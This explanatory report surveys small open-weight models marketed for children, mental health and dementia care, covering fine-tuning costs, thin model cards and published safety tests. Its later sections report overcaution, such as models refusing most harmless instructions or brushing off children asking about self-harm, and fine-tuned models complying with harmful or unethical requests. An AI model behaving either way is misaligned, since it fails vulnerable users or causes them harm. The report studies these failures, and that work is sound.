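# Governing small open AI models offered for children, mental health and eldercare

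## What are these models, and how do they reach vulnerable people?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and a chatbot is a language model trained to hold a conversation. The best-known chatbots run on their owners' servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. Small models (here, language models with up to about 10 billion parameters) run on a laptop or a phone. Anyone can also train such a model a little further, for instance on bedtime stories or counselling transcripts, and upload the result to a public site with a description of whom it suits. Some uploaders describe their models as suitable for children, and others for people with anxiety or depression, or for old people living with dementia.

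The uploader may be a university team or a teenager with a free account, which makes these models awkward to govern. A regulator may have only a username to start from, rather than a manufacturer as with a car seat.

### The supply chain

Most of these models begin with a large technology company that trains a general-purpose base model and gives the weights away. Google does this with Gemma, Meta with Llama and Microsoft with Phi. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those under 10 billion parameters accounted for roughly three quarters of downloads. By February 2026, 69% of new adaptations were based on the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

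Someone else then makes a fine-tune by continuing the base model's training on a smaller, specialised dataset until it tells stories or answers like a counsellor. The base model's maker has little control over this beyond the licence terms.

The fine-tuner uploads the result to a model hub, a site where users publish, describe and download models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, had 13 million users in 2025, according to its spring report (Hugging Face, 2026). In August 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia moved to buy the company for $12.9 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (*英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*). Each model on the hub has a page with its files and a model card, a description that the uploader writes. A card can cover the model's purpose, training data, test results, intended use, limitations and likely biases (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026, *A Large-Scale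 Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*), but many uploaders leave most of that blank.

Models often come in formats that suit research computers, and volunteers convert and compress them to run on ordinary ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of such intermediaries between the base makers and the public. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the account with the largest share of downloads (16.4%) was lmstudio-community, which repackages other people's models for a desktop program. The file that ends up on a phone may therefore have passed through three parties, only one of which wrote the model card.

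Users see only the last step, when the model reaches them through a web demo, an app or a device. A Space is a demo hosted on Hugging Face that lets visitors use a model in their browser without installing anything. theCUBE Research counted 1.44 million Spaces in August 2026, up from one million in January. Makers of phone apps, talking toys and home speakers can put the model on the device, or keep it on a server and have the device send the conversation there. The user of an app or a toy sees a brand name and hears a voice, but the model card stays on the hub, and a parent who buys a talking bear has no reason to know that model hubs exist.

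### What a fine-tune costs

Fine-tuning a model takes far less computing than training a base model, mostly because of a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores most of its parameters in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices: A, with d rows and r columns, and B, with r rows and k columns. For an input X, the layer then computes XW + XAB. The fine-tuner trains r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. A variant, QLoRA, also stores the frozen W at low precision, four bits per number, so that fine-tuning fits on one graphics processor.

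Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI*, describe most of the path from small open models to a phone app. They wanted a psychiatric screening tool that soldiers and others could use without any data leaving the phone. They trained three models, Gemma, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2, each with at most 3.8 billion parameters, on about 333 of the 500 simulated psychiatrist-patient conversations in a dataset they had published on Hugging Face. (Another passage of the paper gives a figure of about 2,000 records.) Training took 25 to 35 minutes per model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, through Google's Colab service. They then compressed the models to about 4.9 gigabytes in all and put them into an app with one mode for clinicians and another in which patients screen themselves.

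Each of the three models cost about a dollar to train, not counting the work of preparing the data. This estimate uses the market rent for an H100, a newer and faster processor, which was about $2 an hour in December 2025, according to *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025).

Other teams report similar or smaller efforts. *Train the Trainers* (2026) reports that a psychiatric assessment model took 494 seconds, a little over eight minutes, to train on one A100 GPU. *MoPHES* (2025) describes two fine-tunes of a half-billion-parameter model, both meant to run on a phone. One rates the severity of the user's anxiety and depression, and the other chats with the user.

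Training data is also fairly easy to get. In *MentalChat16K*, Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025) publicly released about 16,000 pairs of counselling questions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, generated 9,775 of them. The rest are machine paraphrases of real sessions between coaches and people caring for hospice patients, nearly all of them women. The team fine-tuned seven models on the data, each on a single processor. Human and automated judges generally preferred the results to the untuned versions, and the team saw no errors or fabrications in its evaluations, but it still advised against practical use for now. The dataset has stayed online, and *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) uses it to tune Google's Gemma 4 E4B for mental-health counselling.

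Testing whether the fine-tuned model behaves well with its intended users is still expensive. Bandara and colleagues added safeguards, including prompts that direct users who show signs of acute risk to human help. Their only evidence on response times was a recording of one demonstration, in which the phone took 7.5 to 8 seconds to show its first words, and they say this is not a benchmark. Someone working alone can repeat the dollar's worth of training, skip the safeguards and upload the result. The little independent testing of such models gives reason to worry about this.

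### How many there are, and what a download count shows

Erfan and colleagues counted 2,942,466 public model records in a 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face. Users had created 100,576 of them in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025. By late October 2026, the counter on the site's *Models* page was at 3,192,960. These totals include image generators, speech recognisers and many other kinds of model, so they cannot be used to count the chatbots aimed at children or patients.

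Only 97,940 of the records in the snapshot, 3.3%, had more than 100 downloads. The other 2.8 million make up most of the long tail of models that each have few users. Erfan and colleagues set the cutoff at 100 because analysing every model would have taken too much computing and run into the hub's limits on automated requests, and because a model with hardly any downloads offers little evidence that anyone reuses it. They warn that their findings may not hold for models below the cutoff, which would most likely include a hobbyist's storyteller.

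Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* page, the hub counts every request for a particular file in each model, by default a small settings file called config.json, including requests that only check the file's details without downloading it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that repeat requests from the same user are counted, so one person who loads a model every morning adds about thirty downloads a month. Automated tests for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, also fetch an old model called OPT-125M. Longpre and colleagues give this as an example of downloads that reflect hardly any use.

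The download count also understates use. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and copy it to its own machines without downloading it again, and that cloud services keep their own copies. Hugging Face's numbers leave out other hubs, such as ModelScope. I expect this undercount to matter more than the inflation for the models at issue here. A single download may be all that is recorded for a Space that loads a model once and serves a thousand visitors, or for a toy maker that ships the model in fifty thousand toy bears.

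All the published counts show a long tail of rarely downloaded models, but they disagree about its size. Longpre and colleagues, who counted one download per user per day, found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models (45%) had reached 200 downloads by August 2025. Hugging Face's spring report likewise puts about half of all models below 200, but theCUBE Research puts 85.6% below 200 lifetime downloads in 2026. Growth of the hub cannot explain the gap, since 851,000 models would still be 29% of the 2.96 million there in August 2026, about twice the share that theCUBE's figure implies. Erfan and colleagues' figure of 3.3% looks lower still, probably because the hub's API by default reports downloads over the past 30 days rather than a model's lifetime.

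According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. A regulator could therefore cover nearly all recorded downloads by reviewing about 45,000 models, but would still miss a storytelling model that forty families use.

### Why these groups, and why anyone would want such a model

Children tend to believe a confident voice, and a six-year-old cannot reliably tell when a machine has made something up. People in mental distress may turn to a chatbot when a bad answer would do the most damage, and their illness can make bad advice harder to dismiss. Dementia weakens the memory and judgement that adults use to catch mistakes. Someone who has forgotten taking their eight o'clock tablet may take another at nine if a voice tells them to. Many older people need no special protection, and the concern here is with those who depend on care.

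There are good reasons to want a small model, and privacy comes up most often. Bandara and colleagues cite research showing that members of the armed forces are less likely to seek treatment when they believe their commanders may see the records. A model that runs entirely on the phone sends nothing out, but this also means that no one at a company can notice when it is giving bad advice or switch it off.

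Cost and waiting time matter as well. *Menta* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites waits of 3 to 18 months for mental health care, depending on the region. The paper's model, a fine-tune with 4 billion parameters, runs on an iPhone 15 Pro Max in about 3 gigabytes of memory. It sorts social media posts by signs of stress, depression and suicidal thinking, and does not chat.

Other users have no reliable internet connection. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes a chatbot with about a billion parameters that runs offline on a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory. The uncompressed fine-tuned model took 46 seconds to produce its first word, while a compressed version took under six seconds.

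Over 75% of the models on Hugging Face that list any language list English, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), so speakers of smaller languages may find that a fine-tune is the only specialised tool they can get. *CARE* (2026) describes one for online counselling, trained on 12,100 Hebrew and 9,970 Arabic utterances from counselling chats. At 12 billion parameters, it is slightly too big to count as small here, but training it needed only one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. The model drafts suggestions for a human counsellor, which is safer than talking to the person in distress on its own.

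### Three invented model cards

The three cards below are fictional, but each resembles something a person could make with the tools described above.

Card A is for a storytelling model that a student made by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on two thousand short stories written by a larger chatbot. The student uploaded it free of charge. The card reads: "Makes up bedtime stories with your child as the hero. Safe for ages 6 and up." It lists no tests. Anyone can request a story through a Space.

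Card B comes from a start-up with two employees, who tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on a public set of counselling questions and answers. Its headline is "Your CBT companion for anxiety and depression", referring to cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that aims to change habits of thought and behaviour. Further down, in smaller type, the start-up adds, "Not a replacement for professional help." The weights are free, and the company also sells a phone app that uses the same model.

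A hobbyist whose mother has dementia wrote Card C. The model has 1 billion parameters and runs offline on a small computer with a loudspeaker in the kitchen. The card reads: "A patient companion for people with dementia. Chats about old times and reminds them to take their medicines." The family types the tablet names and times into a text file, and the model turns them into spoken reminders. The hobbyist uploaded the model in case it helped someone else. The hub shows 23 downloads, some probably the hobbyist's own.

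## What do the model cards claim, and what backs the claims?

A parent or carer who finds a small model on a hub has little besides its model card to judge it by. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Google researchers Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed releasing each model with one of these short documents, to clarify what the model is for and discourage its use in settings it doesn't suit.

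The original card has nine sections, including model details, intended use, test results, training data and ethical considerations. The intended use section lists the main uses, the main users and the out-of-scope uses separately. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022), the out-of-scope entry is for uses that people could easily confuse with the intended ones. On the invented Card B, the "CBT companion", the start-up could use this entry to warn that the model is for practising everyday exercises and not for someone who is thinking about suicide. The factors section covers groups of people for whom a model may work better or worse. Card A's storyteller would need separate results there for six-year-olds and ten-year-olds.

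Mitchell and colleagues illustrated model cards with a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. Each does one narrow task, so its makers can report an error rate. For a model that tells bedtime stories, someone must decide what counts as a bad story before anyone can measure an error rate.

### What the hub asks for

According to Hugging Face's guide *Building a model card*, "Model cards are not a requirement when publishing models", though the guide recommends filling in as many sections as possible. In May 2025, a repository called *mental_health* had no card, so its name was the only clue to its purpose.

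A model card usually opens with machine-readable metadata, such as the language, licence, training data and base model. Uploaders can also add their own tags. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page gives a finance tag as an example. An uploader could add a mental-health tag in the same way, so a suitability claim can be a single word that nobody has checked.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* suggests headings for the text below the metadata and marks some of them as optional. The optional ones include the name of the base model and a section on societal impact, but not direct use or out-of-scope use. The societal impact section suggests the question "Is this model safe for kids to use? Why or why not?" The answer would help parents, but an uploader can follow the template without giving one.

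The template is also written for a team, with the work divided between a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or ethicist who studies how technology affects society. The student behind Card A would have to fill all three roles.

### How much uploaders fill in

The broadest count covers Hugging Face in June 2024. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), narrowed 700,072 repositories to 456,545 ready-to-use models and scanned their cards for completed sections. About 15.9% of the models reported some evaluation, and 2.2% described risks or limitations. The researchers did not count default cards with placeholders such as "More information needed", which some training programs generate, as documentation. Their figure for risks was much lower than an earlier published one.

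To find out which uploaders document risks, Chakraborti and colleagues analysed 7,092 models with public training data and a known size. (The figure is 7,902 in the abstract and introduction, but 7,092 in the sample description and results table.) They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of documenting risks change with each characteristic, holding the others constant. Models with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also documenting risks. Larger teams documented risks more often, and accounts with many models less often.

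Models trained on medical data were no more likely than others to have documented risks. Their estimated likelihood was lower, but the difference (p = 0.035) did not meet the team's threshold of 0.01. These 7,092 models are better documented than most, and 7.9% have documented risks, so the result may not hold for hobbyists who publish only the weights.

High test scores don't indicate a careful uploader either. Among 789 models on a popular Hugging Face leaderboard, each standard deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. The leaderboard combined six tests, including school science, common sense and mathematics word problems, and none of them measures how a model talks to a frightened child.

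The 2026 study by Erfan and colleagues covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The team used software from the security organisation OWASP to produce an AI bill of materials for each model, a machine-readable inventory based on the parts lists that companies keep for software. The software also scores how complete each inventory is:

Score = P × Σ Wᵢ × (fields present in category i ÷ fields in category i)

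The weights W give 20 points each to required fields, metadata and basic identification, 30 to model-card content and 10 to links. The penalty P lowers the total when important fields are missing. The mean score was 54.31 out of 100.

A nearly bare repository scores less than eight points below the average model. All the models earned the 20 points for required fields, which describe the inventory file itself. Adding the lowest value recorded in each of the other categories gives 49.1 points, and a 5% penalty reduces this to 46.6, which is also the lowest score in the study.

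The model-card category averaged 19.51%. The software found technical limitations for 16.74% of models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.76%. Among text generators, 61.6% of the 4,653 that linked both a paper and a dataset listed limitations and 26.4% had a safety assessment, compared with 6.7% and 4.8% of the 48,623 that linked neither. A hobbyist's dementia companion would most likely belong to the second group, if it had enough downloads to be in the study.

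### Why "intended use" came out at zero

Erfan and colleagues found the intended-use field empty for all 97,940 models. The extraction software almost certainly caused this, since at least some uploaders of reasonably popular models had presumably written down what their models were for.

The study's results suggest this. The field for information about training was also empty for every model, yet the software found training datasets for 39.35% of them and training settings for 25.40%. The field for metrics was empty too, although Chakraborti and colleagues had found evaluations on 15.9% of a much larger set of cards. Hugging Face lists "Intended uses & limitations" among the usual sections of a card, so some of these uploaders must have filled it in.

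The cause may be that the software does not handle intended use, which is missing from the 29 fields listed in Aetheris AI's *AI SBOM Generator API Documentation*. That documentation was written for a 2025 version of the tool, and Erfan and colleagues used a later version with a somewhat different list, so this does not prove the cause. Much of the information on cards is also free text, which is hard to sort into fields automatically, as OWASP acknowledges on the tool's page. D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *ALOHA*, had similar trouble with another extraction tool, which they tested on 312 models.

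Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 inventories by hand, but only against the tool's own score reports, so they could not catch information that the tool had missed on the model cards. The figures for limitations and safety risks may therefore be too low.

The software can also err the other way and overstate how much is documented. It recorded a description for 99.99% of models, but only 211 of those descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The "primary purpose" field was also nearly always filled, but in Aetheris AI's example its value is "text-generation", which could apply to both a bedtime storyteller and a suicide-prevention chatbot.

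### The 500 most popular models

Documentation appears much better among the most-downloaded models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026 and found that 498 had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

| Study | Models | How the team looked for risk information | Share with it |
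|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 ready-to-use models, June 2024 | Completed card section, ignoring placeholders | 2.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Field found by extraction software | 9.76% safety risks, 16.74% limitations |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |

The three teams measured different things, so the table does not show a clean trend. Chae and colleagues relied largely on keywords, and a card can contain the right words without any test results. The most common topics were information security (288 models); chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256); and harmful bias (183). These topics would not help a parent much. Many safety sections warned only in general terms that a model might produce harmful content, and gave no test method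 or examples of failure.

Within the top 500, more popular models did not have better documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these keywords, while those from Alibaba's Qwen contained fewer.

We can't learn much about little-used models from this result, because all 500 models are popular. The comparison doesn't show how a model with millions of downloads differs from one with 23. Large companies with staff to write documentation made many of the 500, whereas individuals uploaded about 88% of the models that Chakraborti and colleagues examined. In that team's smaller sample, models with more likes were slightly more likely to document risks. I think the card for a little-known storytelling model will usually be much thinner than those in the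 top 500.

Even popular models' cards often omit where the model's behaviour came from. Developers train many models on text that another model wrote, and Chae and colleagues found that cards rarely disclose this in a standard way. The model in Card A was trained on stories from a larger chatbot, so it may have picked up that chatbot's habits, including how it responds to upsetting questions. A parent could not learn this from the card's two sentences.

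### Whether a developer can forbid a use

Some developers publish an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model. A base-model developer could use such a policy to forbid untested therapy bots if it bound everyone who fine-tuned the model. Chae and colleagues found a reference to an acceptable use policy on only 106 of the 500 cards (21.2%).

About 61% of the 500 models had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences conflict with a separate policy limiting use, and often override it. Meta avoids the conflict by making its policy part of the Llama licence. Google keeps a separate policy for Gemma and refers to it on the model cards.

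Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licence terms mention it, and most Qwen models in the sample have an Apache 2.0 licence. This omission matters for small specialised models because Qwen is the base for more than two-thirds of new adaptations. Someone could turn a Qwen model into a counselling chatbot without seeing Alibaba's restrictions.

Even a policy that the card links to may be hard to enforce. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms behind a link when users had no real notice of them. The developer also cannot see how people use the model on their own machines. A hobbyist who writes "not for clinical use" on a card with a permissive licence faces the same problems and has less money for legal action.

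### What the claims would need

None of these three studies counted cards that recommend a model for children, people with mental health problems or old people, so their figures cannot show how common such claims are or how many come with evidence. The table below sorts the main kinds of claim, using the invented Cards A, B and C as examples.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would support it |
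|---|---|---|
| Audience | "ages 6 and up" (Card A) | Tests with the things children of each age say and ask |
| Safety | "Safe" (Card A) | The harms tested for, with the number of attempts and failures |
| Therapeutic effect | "Your CBT companion for anxiety and depression" (Card B) | A trial comparing users' symptoms with those of a similar group without the model |
| Practical function | "reminds them to take their medicines" (Card C) | A record of correct, late, missed and repeated reminders |
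| Disclaimer | "Not a replacement for professional help" (Card B) | Signs that users notice it and seek help when they need it |

Card A makes two different claims. A storytelling model could use language that suits a six-year-old and still respond badly when the child mentions being hit at home. Tests of the stories alone would not detect this problem.

Claims of therapeutic effect are the hardest to support. An uploader may offer as evidence that a model learned from real counselling conversations, but this describes the training data and doesn't show whether users get better. Ratings of the model's answers are more useful, but they don't show an effect on patients either. The MentalChat16K paper reports good ratings and still advises against practical use, so anyone who trains a model on its dataset and advertises it as a therapist is claiming more than the paper does.

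Card C's claim would be the easiest to check. The hobbyist could run the kitchen computer for a month and compare each spoken reminder with the text file. But this would test only the reminders, not how the model answers when a confused person asks whether to take a second tablet.

Card B's headline advertises help with two illnesses, but the disclaimer below it retracts part of that claim. People who use the start-up's phone app may see neither. Medical-device law determines whether such a disclaimer changes the product's legal status.

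A disclaimer would be more useful if it described a known failure. Suppose Card B included the sentence "In 200 test conversations that mentioned self-harm, the model failed to suggest outside help in 31." A user could act on that, and so could an app maker deciding whether to build on the model. Hugging Face's template already has a place for this information, because it defines a limitation as a likely failure mode.

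Developers may test a model without including the results in its card. The student may have spent a weekend testing the model with a younger brother, but a parent would have to write to the student to find out.

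## How do small fine-tuned models treat children, people in crisis and older people?

Few researchers have tested models like the ones behind the three invented cards. Most have tested general-purpose models, the larger relatives of these fine-tunes, or fine-tunes they made for an experiment. Those tests are still useful because a fine-tune starts with its base model's behavior, and the extra training changes some of it.

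### Why harmless training can weaken safe behaviour

Developers such as Google and Meta usually train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, and later learns to hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. These stages all adjust the same parameters. When a student adjusts them again so that the model writes better bedtime stories, the way it refuses dangerous requests can change too, even if the stories contain nothing harmful.

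Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of general questions and answers. They used versions without any safety-related questions. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests, ranging from threats to medical advice that a chatbot isn't qualified to give. Fine-tuning on either dataset substantially raised the share of these requests that both models fulfilled.

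To test whether the content or the training process was responsible, the team had the Llama model answer the same questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers, so the procedure was the same but the text contained nothing new to the model. This did far less damage. The model was a little safer than before after one pass through the Dolly questions, and slightly less safe after more passes. New material therefore seems to cause most of the harm, which fits a known weakness of neural networks called catastrophic forgetting, where learning one thing overwrites another.

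Earlier work reviewed in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) suggests a second explanation. Safety training often affects mainly the first few words of a reply, and a reply that begins with a refusal tends to continue as one. Training on thousands of replies that go straight to an answer could make a model less likely to begin with a refusal.

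The results of Fraser and colleagues are harder to interpret because their paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, but links to versions without that training. If the team used the linked versions, the models were less safe to begin with, and some of the rise may only reflect the models getting better at following instructions of any kind.

Paramkusham found smaller effects in three chat models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters, about the size of the model on Card A. The training data covered health, law or finance, and the health data consisted of medical exam questions and questions about research papers. Paramkusham gave each model 200 harmful requests and counted how many it failed to refuse. After health training, the share that Google's Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse rose from 1.5% to 11.8%, or from 3 requests to about 24. For Llama 3.2 1B,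 it rose from 8.5% to 13.3%. Legal training barely changed either model. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before the training.

Health training also made both of the safer models less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that language models often answer fluently but wrongly. Gemma's score fell from 0.531 to 0.462. Llama's score rose by about 0.02 after legal or finance training.

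The two studies' results may differ partly because their models were trained on different data. Training on Dolly or Alpaca teaches a model to answer whatever someone asks, while training on exam questions mostly teaches it to choose an option. Counselling transcripts and children's stories are probably more like Dolly and Alpaca, though neither study tested them.

Adding safety examples to the training data can backfire. One of Paramkusham's methods mixed in replies from a public dataset meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless. On average, Gemma then failed to refuse 15.6 percentage points more of the harmful requests than after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the added replies were helpful answers, not refusals, so they taught the model to comply. Someone with good intentions, like the student behind Card A, could make the same mistake.

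### Why the same model can get different scores

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. When Fraser and colleagues ran their 440 requests five times on the same model, the results varied enough that a researcher who ran them only once could have drawn a different conclusion.

Training adds more randomness. Each run begins from a random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. The team trained five copies of each fine-tune with different seeds but the same settings. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Three finance models trained with the same recipe and Paramkusham's safety examples failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the harmful requests. A good result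 for one copy is therefore weak evidence about a copy that someone else trains from the same instructions.

Mistakes in scoring can matter even more. Paramkusham's program recognised refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". Llama's answers often had a curly apostrophe in that phrase, but the program looked for a straight one, so it counted these refusals as harmful answers. As a result, the first version of the paper reported that legal training had raised Llama's failure rate to about 70%. With the apostrophes corrected, the figure was about 10%.

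Many researchers use another language model as the judge, but the marks can then depend on which model they choose. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) re-ran three mental-health benchmarks, including the one that comes with the MentalChat16K dataset. The original judges for that benchmark were no longer available, so the team had newer GPT and Gemini models mark the same answers. The new judges gave lower marks on nearly every measure, with the largest drops for empathy, active listening and understanding of the whole person, and a smaller drop for safety. The good ratings that the creators of MentalChat16K reported in 2025 therefore depended partly on their choice of judges.

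### Tests of fine-tunes that people had already published

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, came closest to testing the long tail of fine-tuned models. They started with about 2,700 Hugging Face models derived from four popular small bases, hand-picked a varied set with informative model cards, and tested each one against its base on 15 public benchmarks. None of the models was for children, patients or old people, and they were better documented than most.

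The paper's averages are misleading about well-meant fine-tuning because they include an untuned predecessor and models deliberately altered to behave badly. The table shows six models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. Each number is the change from the base model in percentage points, and a minus sign means the fine-tuned model did worse.

| Model | Purpose | Not helping with harmful requests | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
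|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Operating other software | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Operating other software | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Operating other software | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| code-instruct | Coding | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Sushi-Coder | Coding | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | General chat | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |

Four of the six models became less safe, and all six lost some knowledge or reasoning ability. Qwen3-1.7B-FC does well in the first column, but it refused far more harmless requests. Such refusals can also fail a frightened child or a person in distress. A model's purpose doesn't predict the result, since the two coding models differ widely from each other, as do the three for operating software.

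Medical specialisation doesn't reliably make models safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models in the role of a robot in a simulated patient room, using 270 harmful instructions such as ignoring a sounding emergency alarm. The median commercial model responded unethically to 23.7% of the instructions and the median open-weight model to 72.8%. Among the open-weight models, smaller and older ones tended to do worse.

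The study compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven were safer than their counterparts and seven were not. The average improvement was 3.4 percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.451). Results varied by model family: the UltraMedical models consistently improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models got worse. In Google's MedGemma family, the 27-billion-parameter version was safer than its counterpart and the 4-billion version was less safe.

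Nakao and Takemoto also tried a free remedy, adding a reminder to behave responsibly to every prompt. Among the 17 worst models, the average rate of unethical responses fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made the small MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, so it would have been useless as an attendant.

### Children

A medically accurate answer to "How are babies made?" can still be unsuitable for an eight-year-old. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces KIDBench, a benchmark for this problem. It contains 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, based on situations that parents, teachers and childcare workers had described online. They cover topics such as bullying, self-harm, sexual boundaries and online privacy. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safety, suitable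 language and emotional support.

The team tested 13 general models, including several with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but none of the many little-used fine-tuned models. When nothing in the prompt suggested a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 for Gemma-3-4B to 3.31. These scores are partly unfair because the models had no way to tell who the user was. When the wording hinted at a child, scores rose by 0.89 points on average. When the team instead told the model that it was "responding to a child aged 7–11", scores rose by 1.67 points, and every model scored above 3.8.

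For Card A, this means one sentence in the storyteller's hidden instructions could do a lot of good. But the student would have to add it to the Space, and anyone who downloaded only the model wouldn't get it.

When nothing hinted at the child's age, 83.8% of the answers about self-harm refused without giving adequate guidance on where to get help. Of 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might be the one hurting them, only 30.8% clearly pointed to someone outside the situation, and 24.6% suggested talking to a parent or family member without excluding the person who might be responsible. This mistake was especially common in the Llama family, which a hobbyist would be likely to use to build a storyteller.

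The small models did worse in longer conversations. Another language model played a child who asked follow-up questions, with five questions per conversation. Answer quality declined most steeply for Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. These models mostly became colder and more likely to refuse, and did not reveal more harmful content. Telling the models the child's age raised their scores but did not significantly slow the decline. Small Llama and Qwen models also did worse in Urdu than in English.

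Arif and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can make a small model better for children. They trained KIDLlama, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on 22,097 answers that had received full marks on every child-safety measure. Three people compared its answers to 90 questions with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, a model more than three times its size. Each preferred KIDLlama more often, in 53 to 56 cases against 27 to 37 for Qwen. In the 16 answers that the team checked for advice about trusted adults, KIDLlama always named a safe person, such as a teacher or school nurse, and the original Llama never did.

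The same judge model shaped KIDLlama's training and marked its automatic tests, so the human comparisons are better evidence, although they are small. KIDLlama also took far more effort than the student's two thousand stories. Six larger models wrote the answers, and the judge model criticised them over two rounds of revision.

### People in crisis

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) reports the largest of these tests for people in crisis, but it includes no small open-weight models or counselling fine-tunes. A team of psychologists, AI researchers and people with lived experience of mental illness collected 2,046 test messages from public mental-health datasets. They gave the messages to five general models, all from 2024 or 2025: Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and older GPT-4o mini.

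A judge model rated every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The share rated harmful ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. These overall rates are low partly because about 60% of the messages did not describe a crisis. For messages about self-harm, the harmful share was 4.80% for Llama 4 Scout and 17.51% for Grok 4 Fast.

The models did better when someone said openly that they were in danger. They struggled with factual questions that hinted at a plan, such as questions about medicines. They often answered these neutrally and in detail, sometimes after a short warning. Other replies gave a stock apology and suggested professional help, which the team considered safe but likely to leave a person feeling dismissed.

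Indirect questions are the greater concern for Card B's "CBT companion". Its training data consists of people describing their problems openly to a counsellor, so it may have seen few examples of someone hiding a crisis behind an ordinary question. The results for the five larger models don't show whether it would do better or worse than they did.

### Mental health more widely

Most conversations about mental health aren't emergencies. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws 610 mental-health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. The 610 cover subjects such as anxiety, medication, sleep and mental health around childbirth, and only 19 are mainly about suicide or self-harm.

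Of the 20 models tested, Qwen3-8B is the clearest example of a small open-weight model. It earned 44.6% of the available marks, compared with 61% to 63% for the five best models. On the 119 hardest conversations, it earned 17.7%, compared with 41.5% for the best model. But it was about level with Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, so a small model isn't necessarily far worse than a paid service.

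GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest, at 0.176. It generated most of the MentalChat16K dataset, so fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on those conversations may teach it to imitate a model that handles mental health much worse than Qwen3-8B already does. The comparison is only suggestive, because the benchmark rewards good medical communication more than counselling skill.

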